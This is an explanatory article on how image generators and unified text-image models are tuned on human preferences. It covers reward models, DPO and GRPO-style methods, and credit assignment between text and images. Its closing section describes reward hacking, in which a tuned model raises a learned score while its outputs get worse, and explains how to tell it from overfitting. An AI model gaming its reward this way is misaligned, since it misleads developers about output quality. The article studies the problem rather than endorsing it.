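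Whether the lower scores are mistakes depends on what people want. For a child with a burnt finger, a bare drawing of a hand under a tap may well be better than a detailed picture. Ba and colleagues mostly assumed that people want the detail, and labelled the detailed images as best without having raters compare them with the plain ones. Their assumption has some indirect support, since ten annotators preferred a generator tuned with the team's new reward model, which doesn't penalise detail, to the untuned version in 70.9% of comparisons. The penalty is also too small to override everything else. In another of the team's tests, PickScore chose a detailed image from a newer generator over a plainer image from an older one 75% of the time.

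*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) provides a clearer case because one image in each pair is correct. One prompt asks for an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch. The wrong image shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong. Other pairs show vehicles, furniture and tableware, or people who fit or don't fit a social stereotype. Six annotators chose the image that better matched the prompt, and the table gives the percentage of pairs in which each rater ranked the correct image higher.

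| | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91 | 86 | 82 |
| ImageReward | 52 | 48 | 62 |
| HPSv2 | 25 | 38 | 38 |
| PickScore | 32 | 34 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 51 | 54 |

A model that couldn't count branches would be right about half the time. PickScore was right in only about a third of pairs, so it tended to favour the wrong image, most likely because that image looked more typical. Measured technical image quality was almost the same in the two sets. GPT-5's result is harder to interpret because it scored each image separately, and Roy and colleagues counted equal scores as failures. Judges that score images one at a time often produce ties, so GPT-5 might have done considerably better if it had seen both images together.

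Roy and colleagues also trained a small judge on pairs of this kind. Training removed this particular fault, and the judge chose the correct image in 91% to 98% of cases, more often than people did. But its choices still agreed with people's only slightly more than chance would predict.

### What matching the vote is worth

A judge that agrees with human raters three times out of four can still be useful. Hu and colleagues had generators produce eight responses to each prompt and let a judge pick one through a knockout tournament. Judges with higher benchmark scores picked responses that did better on separate tests, with correlations above 0.8. When GPT-5 was the judge, the image generator FLUX improved from 73% to 79% on one test.

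Random mistakes also cancel out over many images. HPSv3 gets roughly a quarter of its own test pairs wrong, but when Ma and colleagues ranked 11 generators by their average HPSv3 scores, the ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the human one. Such a model may be accurate enough for a developer who only wants to know which of two generators people will like more.

Combining many judgments doesn't cancel errors that all go in the same direction. Hu and colleagues had judges answer each question nine times and took the majority verdict, which improved the GPT and Gemini models by only about one percentage point, so most of their errors were evidently consistent. Averaging PickScore over a thousand pond scenes would likewise reduce the noise but leave its preference for cats.

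Even a model without these faults would only be predicting votes. Suppose 80 of 100 voters prefer burn guide A, which recommends ice, to guide B. A judge that picks B because ice can damage a burn is marked wrong, so its medical knowledge lowers its measured accuracy on this pair. High accuracy is good evidence that similar raters, given the same question about similar images, would choose the same output as the model. To find out whether a judge can recognise sound first aid, a developer would need pairs labelled by people who know first aid and are asked which guide gives sounder advice.

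## How image generators are tuned on preferences

Once developers have a reward model or a collection of votes, they need a way to change the generator's weights so that it makes more of the images people prefer. Most methods pursue the same goal. They raise the expected reward while keeping the generator close to the reference model, the frozen copy that tuning starts from:

maximise average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model).

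The average covers the training prompts and the images the tuned model makes for them. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tuned model has drifted from the reference model. To compute it, we divide each image's probability under the tuned model by its probability under the reference model, take the logarithm, and average over the images the tuned model makes. The result is zero if the two models are identical.

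The penalty weight β sets how much the reward must increase to justify a given amount of drift from the reference model. Suppose the reference model draws half of the burn guide's pictures in a charming style and half in a plain style, and the reward is 1 for charming and 0 for plain. The best trade-off between reward and drift gives each image a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). The tuned model then draws charming pictures 55% of the time with β = 5, 73% with β = 1, and 98% with β = 0.25.

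In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty's effect by tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available flow model, to draw the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Accuracy on GenEval, a benchmark that checks these things with an object detector, rose from 63% to 95% with or without the penalty. But a separate score for technical image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty, and only to 4.01 with it. When the team used PickScore as the reward, dropping the penalty did not lower quality scores, but the model came to produce only one style and drew nearly the same picture whatever noise it started from. The penalty slowed training, but the team found that stopping an unpenalised run early was no substitute for it.

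The four methods below need different inputs.

| Method | Learns from | Makes new images during tuning? | Needs a differentiable reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | Reward model | Yes | Yes |
| Diffusion-DPO | Recorded pairs | No | No reward needed |
| DDPO and Flow-GRPO | Any score | Yes | No |
| DiffusionNFT | Any score | Yes | No |

### ReFL: following the reward model's slope

A reward model is a neural network, so developers can calculate how a small change to any pixel would change the score. They can then trace that effect back through the generator to its weights, a calculation called backpropagation. Xu and colleagues introduced one such method, reward feedback learning (ReFL), alongside ImageReward in 2023.

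ReFL starts with a prompt and random noise. The generator, which normally takes 40 denoising steps, runs to a random step between 30 and 40 without storing anything for backpropagation. It then takes one more step, storing what backpropagation needs, and predicts the finished image directly. The reward model scores that prediction. In the plain form given by *Hyper-SD* (2024), the loss is the negative of the score. Xu and colleagues scaled the reward term down heavily and alternated it with ordinary pretraining on real captioned images. This keeps the generator near its pretrained state without an explicit KL penalty.

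The method trains on late denoising steps because ImageReward can't usefully score a picture that is still mostly noise. Its scores for images predicted in the first 15 steps were uniformly low, and they generally separated good images from bad only after step 30. Training on the last step alone was unstable, so the method picks a late step at random.

Backpropagation needs more memory for each step it covers. Xu and colleagues covered only one step, so eight 40-gigabyte GPUs were enough. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *DiffusionNFT* that memory and exploding gradients confine such methods to the final, low-noise steps. This limits what the methods can correct, because a picture's layout forms early, and by step 30 it is probably too late to move the tap over the hand. The reward also has to be differentiable. A program that counts apples returns a number, but no gradient to show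 which pixels to change to get another apple.

The typical failure is overfitting, in which the generator learns changes that raise the reward model's score but don't make the images better to people. Xu and colleagues added the pretraining loss partly to slow this down. In their human test on 466 real users' prompts, the ReFL model beat untuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 58.8% of comparisons. The win rate of RAFT, a rival method that repeatedly retrains a generator on its own highest-scoring images, fell from 49.9% after one round to 21.0% after three.

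### Diffusion-DPO: learning from pairs directly

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, came from language models and needs no separate reward model. It uses the formula for the best trade-off in reverse. If a tuned model is the best trade-off for some reward, that reward must be

reward = β × log(tuned probability / reference probability) + a constant for the prompt.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. Developers can therefore skip the reward model and adjust the generator until its implied rewards make the recorded votes likely.

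A language model can compute these probabilities from its tokens, but a diffusion model has no practical way to do so, because it would have to account for the countless denoising paths that could end at the same image. Diffusion-DPO uses the denoising error instead. At each step, we can treat the model's prediction as the centre of a bell curve over possible images. The log-probability of the actual image then falls in proportion to its squared distance from that centre. Under this approximation, a model with a smaller denoising error on an image is more likely to produce it.

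Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, write the resulting loss in terms of four errors:

loss = −log sigmoid(−β × [(E_win − E_win,ref) − (E_lose − E_lose,ref)]).

To make one update, developers take a recorded pair, add noise to both images, and have the tuned and reference models each estimate the noise. E_win is the tuned model's squared error on the preferred image, and E_win,ref is the reference model's. The other two terms are the same errors for the rejected image. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training then lowers the tuned model's error on the preferred image from 0.1000 to 0.0999 and raises its error on the rejected image from 0.1000 to 0.1001, the bracket becomes −0.0002. With β = 5,000, the value used in *SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the loss is then 0.31. β has to be this large because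 the errors differ by so little.

This reduces the compute needed for training because developers don't have to generate images or run a reward model, although they do need a second copy of the generator in memory.

The loss depends only on how the two images compare, so it can stay the same while the model gets worse at producing the image people liked. For example, if the error on the winner rises to 0.1001 and the error on the loser to 0.1003, the bracket is again −0.0002 and the loss is again 0.31. He et al. also point out that the generator keeps changing while the dataset stays fixed, so the comparisons describe images increasingly unlike the ones the generator now makes.

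Another weakness is that the method spreads each vote evenly over the whole picture and the whole denoising process. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToPO*, give the example of a robot with the number 42 on its chest. One image may win only because its 42 is legible, but the update also pushes the model towards that image's background, pose and lighting. Their variant gives more weight to places and steps where the frozen reference model's errors on the two images differ, particularly where the difference concerns something in the prompt. They tuned SDXL, an older open diffusion model, with the variant and with ordinary Diffusion-DPO on the same training budget. In a blind test, raters preferred the variant in 63.3% to 70.7% of comparisons.

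Other variants change where the pairs come from. He and colleagues started with 50,000 human pairs and then had the generator make eight images per prompt and rank them by its own implied reward. They trained on a mixture of these new pairs and the human ones. They compared the result with Diffusion-DPO and with SPO, which applies preferences step by step, all on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| | Human pairs | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 |
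|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | – | 20.62 | −0.01 | 5.38 | 26.21 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 800,000 | 21.07 | 0.21 | 5.48 | 26.57 |
| SPO | 800,000 | 21.20 | 0.16 | 5.68 | 26.75 |
| SAIL | 50,000 | 21.00 | 0.23 | 5.49 | 26.75 |

SAIL scored close to the other two methods with a sixteenth of the human data. This fits a finding cited in *Seeing Through Preferences* that training on a well-chosen 5% of a preference dataset can work better than training on all of it. No method wins overall, because their order changes with the scorer. Learned scoring models produced all four columns of scores, so the table doesn't show which images people would choose.

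Developers can also have a reward model pick the pairs, but its faults then affect the training data. Yuan and colleagues tested this on inpainting, where a generator fills in a missing part of a picture. Nine scoring models each picked the best and worst of several candidate fills, and the researchers ran the same DPO training on each set of pairs. For one generator, BrushNet, GPT-4's average rating on a standard benchmark rose from 79.4 to 82.7 with pairs picked by PickScore. It fell slightly to 78.9 with pairs picked by VQAScore, which measures only how well an image matches its caption.

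### DDPO and Flow-GRPO: rewarding the steps that led to a good image

Policy-gradient methods come from reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions and repeats those that earn rewards. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applied these methods to image generators under the name DDPO. DDPO treats denoising as a series of decisions. At each step, the generator uses the prompt and the current noisy image to select a slightly cleaner one, and only the finished image earns a reward.

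An ordinary diffusion sampler adds a little randomness at every step, so each choice has a probability that is easy to compute, even though the probability of the finished image isn't. DDPO generates some images, scores them, and changes the weights in the direction

sum over steps of [gradient of log(step probability)] × reward.

Training makes every step that led to a high-scoring image more likely. The reward can be any number, including the output of a program that counts apples.

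Tuning a generator with reinforcement learning requires fresh images throughout training, along with a step-by-step record of how the generator made each one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which memory limits allowed DDPO to track gradients through at most two steps. *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) addresses the usual failure, mode collapse, in which the generator keeps producing a few kinds of image that score well and loses the rest.

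Flow models raise a further difficulty. Their standard sampler is deterministic, so the same starting noise always leads to the same picture. No step has an alternative, which means that there are no useful step probabilities to raise or lower. The generator also explores very little, because only the starting noise varies. Liu and colleagues solved this in Flow-GRPO by making the sampler random. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) gives a convenient form of the new step:

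next image = deterministic next image − (σ²/2t) × estimated noise + σ × fresh noise.

Here t is 1 for pure noise and 0 for a finished picture, the reverse of the earlier flow-matching convention, and σ controls the amount of randomness. Each step removes some of the noise the model predicts is in the image and replaces it with new noise. The amounts are chosen so that, at every stage, the images have the same overall distribution as with the deterministic sampler, though the match is exact only for very small steps. With 40 steps, pictures from the random sampler looked just like those from the deterministic one.

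Liu and colleagues found that low randomness slowed learning, while very high randomness ruined the images, so that every reward was zero. They also used only 10 steps during training, which made it more than four times as fast. The resulting pictures had blurred details and drifting colours but were good enough to rank.

GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, is the rule that turns rewards into updates. Older methods trained an extra network to predict how much reward to expect for a prompt. As *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) explains, GRPO uses the average over a group of outputs for the same prompt instead. Each image receives an advantage:

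advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

In an example with made-up rewards, a group of four images for the prompt "a burnt finger under a running tap" has a mean reward of 3. The squared differences from the mean are 4, 1, 1 and 16, which average 5.5, so the standard deviation is 2.35.

| Image | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger on an ice cube | 1 | −2 | −0.85 |
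| Water misses the finger | 2 | −1 | −0.43 |
| Tap is dry | 2 | −1 | −0.43 |
| Finger under the water | 7 | +4 | +1.71 |

Training makes the steps that led to the fourth image more likely and the steps that led to the other three less likely, especially those that led to the ice cube. To prevent overly large updates, GRPO divides each step's current probability by its probability when the generator made the image, and ignores any further gain once this ratio passes a set limit. The KL penalty is easy to add because, for these random steps, it reduces to a multiple of the squared difference between the tuned and reference models' predictions.

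If the four rewards had been 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7, the advantages would be the same, so the best of four bad pictures is reinforced as strongly as the best of four good ones. Bu, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGRPO*, treat this as a flaw, so they also compare each reward with a running average of the model's recent rewards across prompts. They found that training on the easiest prompts in each batch made the generator much worse, training on the hardest barely beat random selection, and training on prompts of medium difficulty gave clear gains.

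Flow-GRPO takes a lot of computing power. Liu and colleagues used 24 GPUs and groups of 24 images. The skills the model learned carried over to new cases. After training on prompts with two to four objects, it drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, compared with 13% before. Besides the loss of variety, long runs can damage the images themselves. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports grid-like patterns that came and went late in Flow-GRPO training.

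### DiffusionNFT: learning from finished images

Zheng and colleagues avoid step probabilities altogether. In DiffusionNFT, the generator makes a group of images with any sampler, including a deterministic one, and training keeps only the finished pictures and their rewards. Each reward becomes a weight r between 0 and 1:

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × (reward − group mean)/Z, with the fraction limited to the range −1 to 1.

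Z is a scaling constant. With Z = 4, the four tap pictures get weights of 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 and 1.

Training then proceeds much as in pretraining, with the network predicting the direction v between fresh noise and a finished picture. The difference is that the loss uses two blends of the current model's prediction, v_new, and the prediction of the older copy that made the images, v_old:

positive prediction = (1 − b) × v_old + b × v_new

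negative prediction = (1 + b) × v_old − b × v_new

loss = r × (positive prediction − v)² + (1 − r) × (negative prediction − v)².

Zheng and colleagues write the constant b as β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty weight. With b = 1, the positive prediction is the new model's own, and the negative prediction is the reflection of that prediction through the old model's. For a picture with r = 1, the loss pulls the new model's prediction towards the correct direction, as in ordinary training. For a picture with r = 0, the loss pulls the reflection towards that direction, so the new model's prediction moves the opposite way.

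For a single picture, the loss is lowest when the new model's prediction has moved from the old one towards v by (2r − 1)/b times the distance between them. With b = 1, the picture of the finger under the water moves the prediction all the way to v. The ice cube moves it away from v by half the distance, and each of the other two pictures moves it away by a quarter. A smaller b makes every move larger, and the team used 0.1 when it wanted rewards to rise faster.

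Without the negative half, rewards collapsed almost at once. Training was also unstable when the images always came from the latest model, so Zheng and colleagues generated them with a slowly moving average of the model instead. The loss has a term for distance from this moving average but none for distance from the original reference model, so many small steps can still add up to a large drift from the original.

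DiffusionNFT doesn't store denoising paths, but it still has to generate and score many images. *CheckDistill* (2026) used it to tune an image editor on 40 A100 GPUs, eight of which ran only the reward model.

### Comparisons under matched conditions

Papers on tuning usually report that their own method wins, so comparisons that hold most things constant are the most useful. Liu and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO with other update rules, using equal-sized groups of images. One rule trained on the best image in each group, another weighted all the images by reward, and a third applied DPO to the best and worst. Flow-GRPO did best on PickScore and object placement, while reward weighting didn't improve over time. DPO came second when the team regularly updated the model that supplied its images, but did worse when the images came from the original, fixed model, which is direct evidence that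 stale pairs hold DPO back.

Zheng and colleagues compared DiffusionNFT with Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with most settings matched. DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster in elapsed time across four single-reward tasks. On GenEval, it reached 0.98 within about 1,000 training iterations, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 after more than 5,000.

The paper also stresses that DiffusionNFT started from only 0.24, which makes the improvement look larger than it is because the team had switched off classifier-free guidance. This standard technique runs the generator with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two outputs. With guidance on, the untuned generator already scores 0.63. The gain in speed is still convincing. However, GenEval was both the reward and the test, so the result shows how well each method raises a given score but is little evidence of whether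 people would like the pictures.

A method's lead may also depend on when the comparison stops. *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a new method, RPO, with Flow-GRPO and the closely related DanceGRPO over the first 50 training steps of a video generator. Flow-GRPO's reward collapsed early while RPO's rose quickly, but Flow-GRPO overtook RPO with more training.

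### Tuning current models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to tune large commercial-grade generators. The developers of Qwen-Image-2.0 describe their tuning as reinforcement learning with learned rewards. Ban and colleagues at Arena used DiffusionNFT for the version of FLUX.2 [dev] that gained 69 points with Arena's voters. They tuned several versions with different reward settings and averaged the changes to the weights.

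They applied the same recipe to Ideogram-4, which was already the highest-rated open model on the site, with 1204 points. The tuned version scored 1224. A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of direct comparisons, but the true gain could be much smaller, because the margin of error was 4 points for the old score and 13 for the new one. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but preference tuning may plausibly improve a generator less when voters already like it.

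## Tuning models that answer with text and images together

When a unified model makes the burn guide, tuning can change two kinds of action: the choice of each token and each denoising step. The two fit into one formula, because the log-probability of the whole guide is a sum over both:

log P(guide) = sum over tokens of log P(token | everything before it) + sum over denoising steps of log P(next image state | current state and everything before it).

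A rater who compares two whole guides gives only one verdict, though. Credit assignment means working out how much each token and denoising step contributed to that verdict.

### Good pictures with bad advice

Suppose a model makes four illustrated guides about burns for one prompt, and the people scoring them know nothing about burns. They give 8 to the two guides with charming pictures and 4 to the two with plain ones. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 2, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The simplest joint methods apply a guide's advantage to every token and every denoising step in it. Training then makes the written advice more or less likely depending on which pictures happened to come with it.

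| | Two guides advising ice | Two guides advising water | Net push on ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed group | Charming (+1), plain (−1) | Charming (+1), plain (−1) | 0 |
| Unlucky group | Charming (+1), charming (+1) | Plain (−1), plain (−1) | +2 |

In the unlucky group, training makes the ice advice more likely, although nobody scored the advice. Such accidents cancel out over many groups if advice and picture style vary independently. But the two may be linked, because each picture depends on the text before it. If the model draws ice cubes more charmingly than taps, responses about ice will keep getting higher scores.

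Better credit assignment would remove the accidental push towards ice, but these scores contain no information about the treatment, so it wouldn't create a push towards water.

Mistakes can also spread from one part of an answer to the next. *Self-correction Optimization for Interleaved Multimodal Generation* (2026) notes that small deviations in early rounds can build up until the subject of the pictures has drifted. If the first picture puts the burn on the wrong hand and the later ones copy it, a low score for the whole guide doesn't show that the mistake began with the first picture.

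### Tuning only the text

The problem is simpler for models that read images but write only text. The first human preference datasets for such models were small. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) lists one with 10,000 human rankings and another with 5,700 examples built from human corrections.

In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for this kind of text on 2.8 million preference pairs. About two million came from a single dataset, and AI models rather than people supplied some of the labels. The reward model is a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model with two small scoring layers on top, and it uses the same pairwise loss that HPSv3 starts from.

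Preferences about text alone were surprisingly useful for judging answers about images. A reward model trained on 63,000 text-only pairs averaged 71.5% on the multimodal benchmarks, compared with 64.0% for one trained on the two-million-pair multimodal dataset. The text-only data contained a lot of mathematics and safety material, which probably explains much of the difference.

The team then used BaseReward to tune a smaller vision-language model with GRPO, sampling eight answers per prompt. They compared BaseReward with a rule that gives 1 to an answer that exactly matches the known correct one and 0 to any other. They also tried a hybrid, which gives 1 for an exact match and otherwise uses the BaseReward score, scaled to between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid.

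| Reward | Mathematics (MathVista) | Conversation (WildVision) | Hallucination benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 61.8 | 48.4 | 43.1 |
| Rule | 63.1 | 46.4 | 46.3 |
| BaseReward | 60.9 | 54.0 | 45.4 |
| Hybrid | 64.3 | 54.0 | 47.5 |

Higher is better in every column. The rule improved mathematics but made conversation worse, while BaseReward did the opposite, and the hybrid matched or beat both on all three. For the burn guide, a developer could combine a check for "cool running water" with a score for how well the text reads. However, the hybrid formula is rather lenient, because a wrong answer with a BaseReward score of 3 still receives 0.95, almost as much as a correct one.

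### One advantage for tokens and denoising steps

In *UniGRPO*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tuned text and image generation together in the simplest case, where a model writes some reasoning about the prompt and then makes one picture. They started with Bagel, an openly available unified model, which they first fine-tuned on their own data.

1. The model writes a group of different reasoning texts for the same prompt and makes a picture from each.
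2. A reward model scores each finished picture. The reasoning gets no score of its own, and neither do the unfinished images.
3. GRPO's usual rule turns each score into an advantage relative to the rest of the group.
4. For every token in the reasoning, training raises the ratio of its current to its original probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, within GRPO's usual limit.
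5. The method does the same for a selection of denoising steps, with the same advantage, using the random sampler from Flow-GRPO.
6. It adds the text and image objectives with equal weight and updates the single network that produced both.

In the earlier example of four tap pictures, the picture of a finger under running water had an advantage of +1.71. Suppose the reasoning behind that picture included the token "under", which had a probability of 0.20 when the model generated it. Raising the probability to 0.22 gives a ratio of 1.1, and the token's term in the objective becomes 1.1 × 1.71 = 1.88. With a limit of 1.2 on the ratio, the term stops growing once the probability reaches 0.24. Every denoising step chosen for the update also uses the advantage of 1.71.

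Liu, Ye and their co-authors changed the usual training method for the image half in two ways. They switched off classifier-free guidance during training, because its extra runs of the network take more compute and become harder to manage as an answer gains more parts. They also replaced the usual KL penalty for drifting from the reference model, because it is weak at steps where the sampler adds a lot of noise. Their version penalises the squared difference between the two models' predictions equally at every step.

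The table below compares joint tuning with tuning each half separately. In every row, the model writes its reasoning before making the picture.

| Part tuned by reinforcement learning | Text alignment | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.777 | 0.82 |
| Text only | 0.808 | 0.88 |
| Image only | 0.821 | 0.86 |
| Both | 0.838 | 0.90 |

Tuning both the text and image halves did best. Both tests are automatic, and the first uses only 150 prompts, with a model judge checking the details of each. The gain also depends on how the halves are tuned together, since a second joint method, with a different update rule for images, collapsed during training.

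The paper acknowledges that a model trained like this may produce good pictures after flawed reasoning. That may be tolerable when the text is only a working note, but the child's parent will follow the text in the burn guide.

Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, reversed the arrangement by scoring the text and leaving the picture unscored. Their model answers questions about blurred or damaged photographs. It can answer directly or first generate a cleaner version of the photograph and reason from that. The reward is

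0.75 × correct answer + 0.10 × valid format + 0.15 × decision,

where the decision term rewards generating an image and then answering correctly, and penalises skipping the image and answering wrongly. As in UniGRPO, one advantage applies to both tokens and denoising steps. Tracking gradients through all 30 denoising steps would take too much memory, so the method records them all but replays just one, chosen at random, in each update. On average, this gives the same image update as using every step.

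On badly damaged photographs, Bagel's average score over six benchmarks was 59.6. Supervised fine-tuning raised it to 63.0, reinforcement learning on the text alone to 63.5, and joint reinforcement learning on text and images to 65.0. The generated images also improved on three automatic measures of picture quality, although the reward did not measure their appearance. So rewarding a model for its final text can train it to make more useful pictures, at least when the answer depends on what the picture shows and a developer already knows the correct answer.

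### Separate scores for separate parts

Developers can also make the reward more detailed. In *AlphaGRPO* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns each prompt into yes-or-no questions, some about content and some about visual quality. A general vision-language model then answers them for the finished picture. Each question's score is P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)), and the reward is the square root of the product of the average content score and the average quality score.

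The prompt "A tree in front partially hides a bench behind it" illustrates the benefit. When asked for an overall score, the vision-language model gave 0.848 both to a picture that matched the prompt and to one that didn't. When asked whether the tree partially hid the bench, it gave the correct picture 0.914 and the wrong one 0.592.

Huang and colleagues also tuned Bagel with HPSv3 and UnifiedReward, two reward models trained on human preferences. TIIF measures how well pictures follow short and long prompts.

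| Reward used to tune Bagel | TIIF, short prompts | TIIF, long prompts | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 78.6 | 84.0 |
| HPSv3 | 78.5 | 77.1 | 83.4 |
| UnifiedReward | 79.2 | 77.3 | 83.7 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 78.9 | 79.5 | 85.1 |

The preference models raised the score on short prompts but slightly lowered the other two. These benchmarks test whether a picture follows the prompt, so the table doesn't show which pictures people would prefer.

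AlphaGRPO can also train a model to criticise and redo its own picture, which makes credit assignment harder. Suppose the first picture scores 0.6 and four attempts to improve it score 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. The group mean is 0.45, so ordinary GRPO would reinforce the two attempts at 0.5 even though they made the picture worse. AlphaGRPO therefore gives the group's lowest score, here 0.1, to every attempt that fails to beat the original. The mean falls to 0.25, and only the attempt at 0.7 has a positive advantage.

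AlphaGRPO's questions are all about the final image, and the text before it shares the resulting advantage. *Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents BRAID, a method for answers that alternate between text and images several times. BRAID rewards a correct final answer, and a model judge also scores every intermediate image for accuracy, coherence, usefulness to the reasoning and whether it might mislead. Each image's advantage combines these scores with the final-answer reward, while the text's advantage depends only on that reward. BRAID raised Bagel's average over seven benchmarks by 5.73 points.

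With this kind of reward, a clear picture of a hand under a tap could earn credit even if the guide scored badly overall. The sentence recommending ice would still receive the whole guide's score, unless developers also scored each passage of text separately.

### IntReal: fine-tuning on both, then tuning the images

The methods above mostly produce one picture or use pictures as working notes. Yu and colleagues worked on complete illustrated answers, using the 100,000 examples in IntReal. To get these examples, they discarded about nine-tenths of the material they collected, because one bad segment ruled out a whole example. They kept 600 examples for testing, 150 from each of IntReal's four categories.

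They first fine-tuned SenseNova-U1, a unified model, to imitate the remaining examples. They then used Flow-GRPO to train only its image generation, giving the model real text and images up to some point and having it generate the next image. The table gives all seven of their measures at each stage, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | How they scored it | Before | Fine-tuned | Then reinforcement learning |
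|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text richness | Model judge: at least as informative as the real text? | 21.8 | 28.2 | 27.8 |
| Text logicality | Model judge: coherent and factually plausible? | 67.3 | 71.8 | 70.5 |
| Image aesthetic | Image-quality model | 79.6 | 75.1 | 78.5 |
| Image diversity | Penalty for near-identical neighbouring images | 88.4 | 87.1 | 93.3 |
| Quantity compliance | Exactly the requested number of images? | 95.3 | 93.5 | 93.8 |
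| Context fidelity | Model judge with a checklist based on the preceding text and images | 87.3 | 83.0 | 85.6 |
| Subject consistency | Similarity to the real image at that point | 63.4 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| Mean | | 71.9 | 72.3 | 73.8 |

Fine-tuning improved the text but made the images less attractive and less faithful to their context. Reinforcement learning then recovered about three-quarters of the loss in attractiveness and three-fifths of the loss in faithfulness, while the text kept most of its gains.

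The rewards were automatic measures, with no direct human votes. For SenseNova-U1, the training settings list only one reward, the score from the image-quality model. The same model supplies the image aesthetic measure, so some recovery on that measure was to be expected. The improvements in context fidelity and image diversity are better evidence, because neither was part of the reward. Yu and colleagues also repeated the evaluation with a different model judge. Under that judge, the overall gain from fine-tuning disappeared (71.6 before, 71.5 after), but the model still reached 73.1 after reinforcement learning.

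Experts made 750 comparisons between outputs from five models, 150 for each of five measures, to check the automatic measures against human judgement. The measures agreed with the experts 83.3% of the time. The check left out image aesthetic, because developers had already aligned the image-quality model with human judgements, and quantity compliance, which is a simple count. Some of the comparisons were probably easy, since one of the five models, Google's NanoBanana2, scored 90.8 on text richness, while no open model in the study reached 30. The experts also judged one measure at a time, so the 83.3% figure doesn't show how often IntReal predicts which whole answer people prefer.

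Text logicality is the measure most likely to detect the error about ice in the burn guide, because its judge checks for factual errors. It wasn't used as a reward. Even if it had been, reinforcement learning on images alone couldn't have corrected the text.

### Human preferences for whole answers

Very little published work appears to tune a generator directly on human preferences between interleaved responses. UniGRPO comes closest among the methods here because its reward model was trained on users' preferences, but that model scores only how well a single picture fits a prompt. CLEAR and BRAID rely on known correct answers, AlphaGRPO on a model's answers to questions, and IntReal on automatic measures.

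Suitable data has been hard to find. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025), which introduced UnifiedReward, reported that no human preference dataset covered both understanding and generating images, so the paper merged existing datasets into about 236,000 samples. The samples cover these skills in separate tasks, so they don't show how people weigh text against images within one answer.

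*InterMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected human judgements much closer to what such tuning needs. Models at the time were poor at producing answers that mixed text and images, so the team had language models build illustrated conversations by calling image generators, editors and search tools. Annotators provided 32,459 sets of preferences. They first rated each turn on four qualities, including text quality and whether the images matched the text, and then rated the whole conversation on five more. The team used these ratings to train judge models that predict human preferences.

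Rating each turn separately should help with credit assignment, and judges did learn better from ratings of single turns than of whole conversations. AI annotators were a poor substitute for people, agreeing with them about 60% of the time on single turns and markedly less on whole conversations.

Even people may not judge the parts of a response separately. Ratings of how well images matched the text correlated strongly with ratings of how good the images looked, with correlations as high as 0.81. Chen and colleagues suggest that people need to see an image clearly before they can judge whether it fits the text. Attractive images may also have made annotators more generous about everything else, in which case their ratings of the text would partly reflect the images' appeal.

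## Reward hacking: when the score rises and the output gets worse

Tuning reinforces whatever the reward model scores highly, including outputs it overrates. Reward hacking means raising the score without improving the output, and it requires no intention to cheat. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes the clearest case, in which scores rise while people judge the images to be worse. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines it more generally as worse performance on a goal, caused by tuning on an imperfect stand-in for it.

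Suppose people slightly prefer first-aid pictures with warm light. A generator tuned on their votes might begin by adding a little glow to a burn guide, which readers like. If the score keeps rising with the glow, training will keep adding more until the skin is orange and nobody can see where the burn is.

### Overfitting and welcome changes in style

In ordinary overfitting, a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, so a developer can detect it by using the same reward model to score outputs on prompts kept out of training. That check doesn't work for reward hacking, because a trick such as extra glow raises the score on new prompts too. A change in style that people like also raises the score on both sets of prompts, so a developer needs fresh human judgements to tell it from hacking. When people speak of overfitting to a reward model, which Xu and colleagues tried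 to slow down in ReFL, they usually mean reward hacking.

| | Reward on training prompts | Reward on new prompts | Blind votes against the untuned generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Rises | Stalls or falls | Little gain on new prompts |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Rises | Stall or fall |
| A new style that people like | Rises | Rises | Rise |

A change can be welcome at first and become hacking later in the training run, as the glow does. Votes can show whether a change is hacking only if the aim was to please voters rather than, say, to give sound first-aid advice.

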